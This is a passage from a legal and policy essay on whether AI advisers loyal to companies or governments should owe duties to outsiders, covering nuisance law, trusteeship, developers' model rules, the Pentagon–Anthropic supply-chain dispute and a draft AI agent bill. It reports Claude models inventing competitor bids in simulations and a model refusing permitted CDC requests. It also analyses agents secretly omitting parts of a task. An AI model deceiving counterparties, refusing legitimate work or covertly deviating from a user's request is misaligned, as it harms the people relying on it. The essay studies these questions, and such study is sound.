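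The experimenter would also vary *k*, the share of outsiders' losses that the company has to pay, using values above and below 0.16. A purely loyal adviser would recommend launching early below that value and finishing the tests above it, while an adviser that counted everyone's losses equally would never recommend launching early. If advisers with a duty of loyalty recommended launching early more often at a *k* of 0.1 than advisers with only the facts, the duty would have made the advice more dangerous to outsiders. If they recommended finishing the tests more often at 0.2, the duty would have made them better at noticing the company's own risks, and outsiders would benefit.

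The experimenter could record more than the adviser's recommendation. In some trials, she could supply rough sales data instead of a fixed gain and check whether the adviser lowered its profit forecast when the danger to the public was greater. A lower forecast in those cases would reveal the kind of disguised motive that a duty of candour forbids. She could also count how many answers mentioned the people at risk.

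The experiment would need dozens of different cases, including some about delegation, and models from several developers, because asking one model the same question a thousand times would mostly measure its response to that wording. Some cases should come from old business decisions with the names changed, to make them harder for the models to recognise as tests. Another group of advisers could read that they owe loyalty to the company and reasonable care to the people its decisions might injure. If this group still recommended the early launch as often as the advisers who owed only loyalty, adding a sentence about outsiders to an adviser's instructions would not be enough to protect those outsiders.

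## Duties owed to outsiders directly

Requiring an adviser to take reasonable care of outsiders is one way to protect them. A court or legislature could instead put the duty on the company or government that takes the advice, and leave the adviser's duty of loyalty unchanged. Lawmakers could also require the adviser to be loyal to several parties, and developers could train limits into the system. These approaches differ in who can enforce them, and some would make principals less willing to tell their advisers the truth.

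### A duty not to shift costs onto the public

Jack Balkin's concept of "information fiduciaries" protects a company's users. To protect everyone else, Balkin (2016), in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, proposes the concept of "algorithmic nuisance". In ordinary law, a nuisance is an activity that unreasonably interferes with other people, such as a factory whose smoke blackens the neighbours' washing. Balkin also warns against the "homunculus fallacy", the false belief that a program has a little person inside it with its own intentions. If hiring software keeps rejecting good applicants, it is more useful to ask whether the company is saving money in a way that harms other people than to ask what the software meant to do.

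Balkin returned to the idea in a later article. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he would treat algorithmic nuisance like pollution and make those who cause it "internalize the costs they shift onto others". The review also mentions the pressure on people to arrange their lives to suit an algorithm. Suppose a woman hears that hiring software marks down anyone with a career gap. If she then decides not to take six months off to nurse her father, the software has harmed her even though no company has rejected her.

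The company would owe this duty to the public, and its adviser would take on no new duty. In the delegation case, a loyal adviser would recommend keeping human staff if the duty made the company pay for more than 30 of the 200 that outsiders lose.

Some of the 200 would probably fall outside the duty. A buyer who bargains a supplier down by $10 gains what the supplier loses, as happens in ordinary competition. An applicant rejected by a carelessly designed filter has a stronger complaint. A court or regulator would have to decide which harms a company may impose on outsiders. Until then, companies might avoid some useful systems for fear of being sued.

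Nuisance law does have an advantage when the harm is spread among many people, few of whom would sue on their own. When a nuisance affects the public, government lawyers can usually sue on everyone's behalf, and a judge can order the activity to stop. In the testing case, that order could in principle come before the launch. But the judge would want strong evidence that the model was dangerous, which the three months of tests were supposed to provide.

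### Loyalty to several parties

An adviser could instead owe loyalty to the outsiders as well as to the company. In 2003 the business ethicist Alexei Marcoux objected to a similar idea, that managers are fiduciaries for employees, customers and suppliers as well as shareholders. He argued that a fiduciary has to put the beneficiary's interests ahead of other people's, and that nobody can do this for two parties whose interests conflict. For example, a purchasing adviser can't put both the company and its suppliers first when they are haggling over one price.

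Trustees often serve people whose interests conflict. For example, a mother and daughter who share a trust fund may want different investments, since the mother needs income now and the daughter will inherit whatever is left. The law requires the trustee to be impartial, which means treating both fairly under the terms of the trust, but not doing the best possible thing for each of them.

This shows that loyalty to several people is possible but depends on the terms of the trust. The person who set up the fund decided that the mother would get the income and the daughter the rest. No such document sets out what share of a bargain a company's suppliers should get. An adviser told to be impartial between the company and its suppliers would have to invent the terms, and both sides could reasonably complain about the result.

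The directors of a public benefit corporation also have to balance several interests. But Delaware lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue over that balance, so outsiders whom the company harms depend on one of those shareholders caring enough to sue.

In the testing case, an adviser equally loyal to the company and the public would recommend finishing the tests, because the expected harm is five times the gain. But the head of the company might never ask for its advice. The English law firm that acted for both the buyer and the seller of a site couldn't be honest with one client without betraying the other. An adviser also loyal to the company's rival would face the same conflict over the company's launch date. The company would either hide the date from the adviser or hire a different one.

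A weaker duty to outsiders avoids much of this trouble. An estate agent can be loyal to the seller and still owe the buyer an honest answer about the condition of the roof. Marcoux's objection doesn't apply, because it concerns fiduciary duties and the agent isn't the buyer's fiduciary. Likewise, an AI purchasing agent could have a duty not to lie to a supplier and still be free to press him for the lowest price.

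### States as trustees of humanity

Some scholars of international law think governments already owe something to foreigners. In 2013, Eyal Benvenisti argued that states are trustees of humanity as well as of their own citizens. He compared the modern world to a crowded apartment building, where each family's actions affect all the others. In his view, a government may still put its own people first, but it should consider the foreigners its decisions affect, give them a chance to be heard, and avoid harming them when it can do so with little or no loss to itself.

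Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent developed a broader theory in 2016. They argued that a state holds its powers in trust for the people under its authority, and that international law gives it those powers on the condition that it respects their human rights. In their view, states also hold some responsibilities jointly on behalf of humanity.

These duties could help a country that can't retaliate, such as the small neutral one whose hospitals might shut down because two powerful states are racing to deploy military AI. Suppose one of the racing governments could fix the dangerous fault by waiting a week, with almost no loss of military advantage. If that government accepted Benvenisti's duties, its adviser should recommend the delay. If waiting would lose the government its lead, it would still have to consider the hospitals, but the duties might allow it to deploy without the delay.

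The main objection is that hardly anyone could enforce the duty. Foreigners can't vote the government out, and its own courts will often refuse to hear their claims. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its authority. A duty to give reasons would have some effect, because journalists and allies could ask why a government ignored a warning. But governments keep military AI secret, so in a race they could often avoid giving reasons.

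Another objection is that citizens elect a government to look after them and never agreed to make sacrifices for strangers. Benvenisti's theory offers a partial answer, which is that it is also undemocratic when a powerful state's decisions govern the lives of people abroad who have no vote on them. This is a good reason to hear those people, but it doesn't settle how much a government may ask its own citizens to give up.

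The theory matters less for the company in the testing case because the company isn't a state. But the theory could give the company's government a reason to require the tests, even if most of the people at risk lived abroad.

### What developers tell their models about other people

Developers can act without waiting for courts or governments. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It names Claude's principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and the users. Everyone else in a conversation is a non-principal. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but shouldn't represent the other side's interests. It should also weigh possible harm to third parties when it decides whether to help with a task, and it should never do a few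 things for anyone, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties.

In the delegation case, these rules would let a purchasing agent bargain hard but not invent a cheaper bid from a competitor. Claude models invented such bids in the vending machine simulations, so a rule in the constitution doesn't guarantee that the models will follow it. In the testing case, the adviser could tell the head of the company that the launch was too dangerous, or openly decline to help with it, but it shouldn't fake a sales forecast to stop her.

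OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, sets a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the businesses that use the model, then instructions from users. Neither businesses nor users can override certain limits on dangerous help. But the Spec also says the model shouldn't act as an enforcer of law or morality, for example by reporting a user on its own initiative. This makes it easier for the head of the company to speak frankly, but it also means the model won't warn the public if she gets the help she wants from another system.

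Neither document gives an outsider a right against anyone. The developer writes the rules, trains the model on them and can change them, so it is the only party that can enforce them. This is awkward in the testing case, where the principal is an AI company and, if it consults its own model, will have written the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

Developers' rules can also hinder users who have good reasons for what they ask. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing suggested that the agency was unhappy with the result. But the incident came up again in a much bigger dispute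 over whether the government could trust a supplier that limits what its model will do.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The national security version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Its usage policy allowed work such as offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

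Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. It said that giving up its limits on these uses would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

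The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, and said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the limits, but only if the department called the company in real time to ask, and a commander under attack can't wait for an answer.

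Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. According to Lawfare's summary, the government also worried that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private view of morality could endanger soldiers and civilians.

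The argument about who should decide is serious. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a country whose suppliers each imposed their own foreign policy would be hard to defend. But the argument mainly supports buying from someone else, which the department was free to do. The government's response was much harsher. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

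The department relied on two laws, and courts have reached opposite results under them. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism of the government, and that it had no real basis for fearing sabotage. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or alter a model once the department had it, and the department could test each model before using it. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security, which Lin thought inconsistent with calling it a threat.

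On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person", so the government didn't have to show that Anthropic was hostile. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

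They also gave less weight than Lin to Anthropic's lack of access to models in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that they thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited the model's past refusals of government requests, even though Anthropic had later resolved those refusals. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that she thought the law didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

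On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's order still blocks the first designation, while the second lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it.

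The two limits were terms in a contract, and the people they would protect had no part in it. An American under surveillance couldn't have sued to enforce them, and Anthropic couldn't check whether the department obeyed them. Hegseth also told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. If only one developer insists on a limit, the customer may therefore just use another developer's model.

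Anthropic has said that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But it was worth almost $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A large developer can therefore survive losing even a very important customer over a limit of this kind, though a small company that depended on military contracts might have given in.

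The appeals court's reasoning could also make developers more reluctant to build protection for outsiders into models they sell to the military. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. If the ruling stands, training a model to refuse dangerous orders could give the Pentagon a reason to exclude its developer. Henderson's view would at least protect developers who are open about their limits. That rule seems better for both sides, since customers can plan around refusals they know about in advance.

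### When refusing a user could be a breach

The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" in its own contracts, whereas the AI AGENT Act would give ordinary users a right that no contract could take away. The June draft bars an agent from managing a user's affairs in a way inconsistent with her "directions or reasonable expectations". If she tells the agent to do something lawful that would hurt a stranger and it refuses, it may seem to have broken the law.

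Openly refusing a task at the start probably wouldn't be a breach. The draft forbids the agent from accessing or managing the user's accounts in the wrong way, and an agent that refuses does neither. For example, if an agent refuses a landlord's request to post the home address of a tenant who gave him a bad review, the landlord is still free to post it himself.

Refusing halfway through is riskier. If the agent agrees to sell a man's concert tickets but backs out an hour before the show because it learns the buyer is a tout, the man may be left with worthless tickets. He could argue that the agent caused him foreseeable harm or failed to act with the care and diligence the draft requires.

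An agent that secretly refuses part of a user's request would almost certainly breach its duty to that user. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest shirt and the agent leaves out sellers with poor labour records without telling her. She expected it to search all sellers, and a sentence in the provider's terms of service probably wouldn't change that. The agent should show her the cheapest shirt and tell her about the seller's labour record.

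The draft restricts an agent most when it tries to warn the victim. The agent may share a user's data only as far as reasonably necessary to provide the services she asked for. An agent that refused to make a false refund claim and then told the shop about it would probably violate that rule. Some other law might require a warning in an extreme case, such as a plan to kill someone, but the draft itself contains no exception for such cases.

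Riedl and Desai write that a principal's authority never supersedes the law, so a user can't reasonably expect her agent to commit fraud for her. The draft mentions the user's directions separately from her reasonable expectations and doesn't say that the directions must be lawful, but a court would probably infer that requirement, as agency law does. The court would have no similar reason to excuse an agent that disobeyed a lawful but harmful instruction.

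Even if most open refusals are safe, the uncertainty could lead a cautious company to decide that helping is safer. A user who is refused can complain to the FTC, but the stranger protected by the refusal generally can't. A policy of refusing certain tasks would also produce the same refusal thousands of times, and under the draft a provider is responsible for any pattern of violations.

Regulators could fix some of this without changing the bill. The FTC may set special terms for agents in particular commercial settings after considering privacy, financial security and personal safety. It may also recognise independent certifiers whose approval creates a presumption that an agent has met its duties. The FTC or a certifier could approve a published list of things an agent won't do. But Congress could settle the matter more reliably by adding that an agent doesn't breach its duties when it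 promptly and openly refuses to do something that would seriously harm another person.

Such a rule would leave determined users with other options. Riedl and Desai point out that a malicious user with the necessary computers and skill can run a model that has never had alignment training. The rule would still stop many people who are willing to do harm only if it is easy.

### Liability, fees and treaties

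Lawmakers can also leave the adviser's loyalty unchanged and make harming outsiders unprofitable for the principal, as liability does. The adviser would not have to betray secrets or divide its loyalty, and the principal could tell it everything. But liability fails when nobody discovers the harm, when the harm comes decades later, or when the principal can't pay.

A fee due at launch would avoid all of those problems. In the testing case, skipping the tests gains the company 100 and exposes it to 25 of direct harm. A fee of more than 75 on launching an untested model would make a loyal adviser recommend the tests, even if outsiders could never sue. A fee of more than 90 would also work on the company too small to pay for a disaster, whose expected liability could never exceed 10. The government would collect the fee, so outsiders would get safer models but no compensation unless the law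 set some of the money aside for them.

But the government would have to estimate the harm in advance, and its estimate could be badly wrong. If it expected outsiders to lose 475 and charged that full amount, but the true expected harm to everyone was only 50, the fee would block a launch that did more good than harm. In the delegation case, a flat fee of more than 30 on using AI agents would stop the company from delegating, but a careful employer whose agents treated applicants better than human recruiters did would also have to pay it. A fee based on how many good applicants the agents rejected would be fairer, but someone would have to measure that number.

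A treaty can do for two governments what a fee does for two companies. If both governments promise to make their AI companies finish three months of tests, neither country's companies fall behind the other's by waiting. The governments would owe this duty to each other, so the neutral country with the hospitals could complain only if it had joined the treaty. Each government would also need to check that the other was keeping its promise, so both would have to let inspectors see work they would rather keep secret.

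Companies lobby, so their advisers would also advise them on whether to support these rules. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a fee of more than 1 for racing would make both companies hold, and each would end up with 3 instead of 1. Loyal advisers should therefore recommend supporting the fee. In the joint-gain game, the fee would have to be more than 2 to make both companies hold, and each would end up with 3 instead of 4, so the same advisers would recommend fighting it. A legislature that acted only when the companies agreed would pass the fee in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the joint-gain game, where only outsiders need it.
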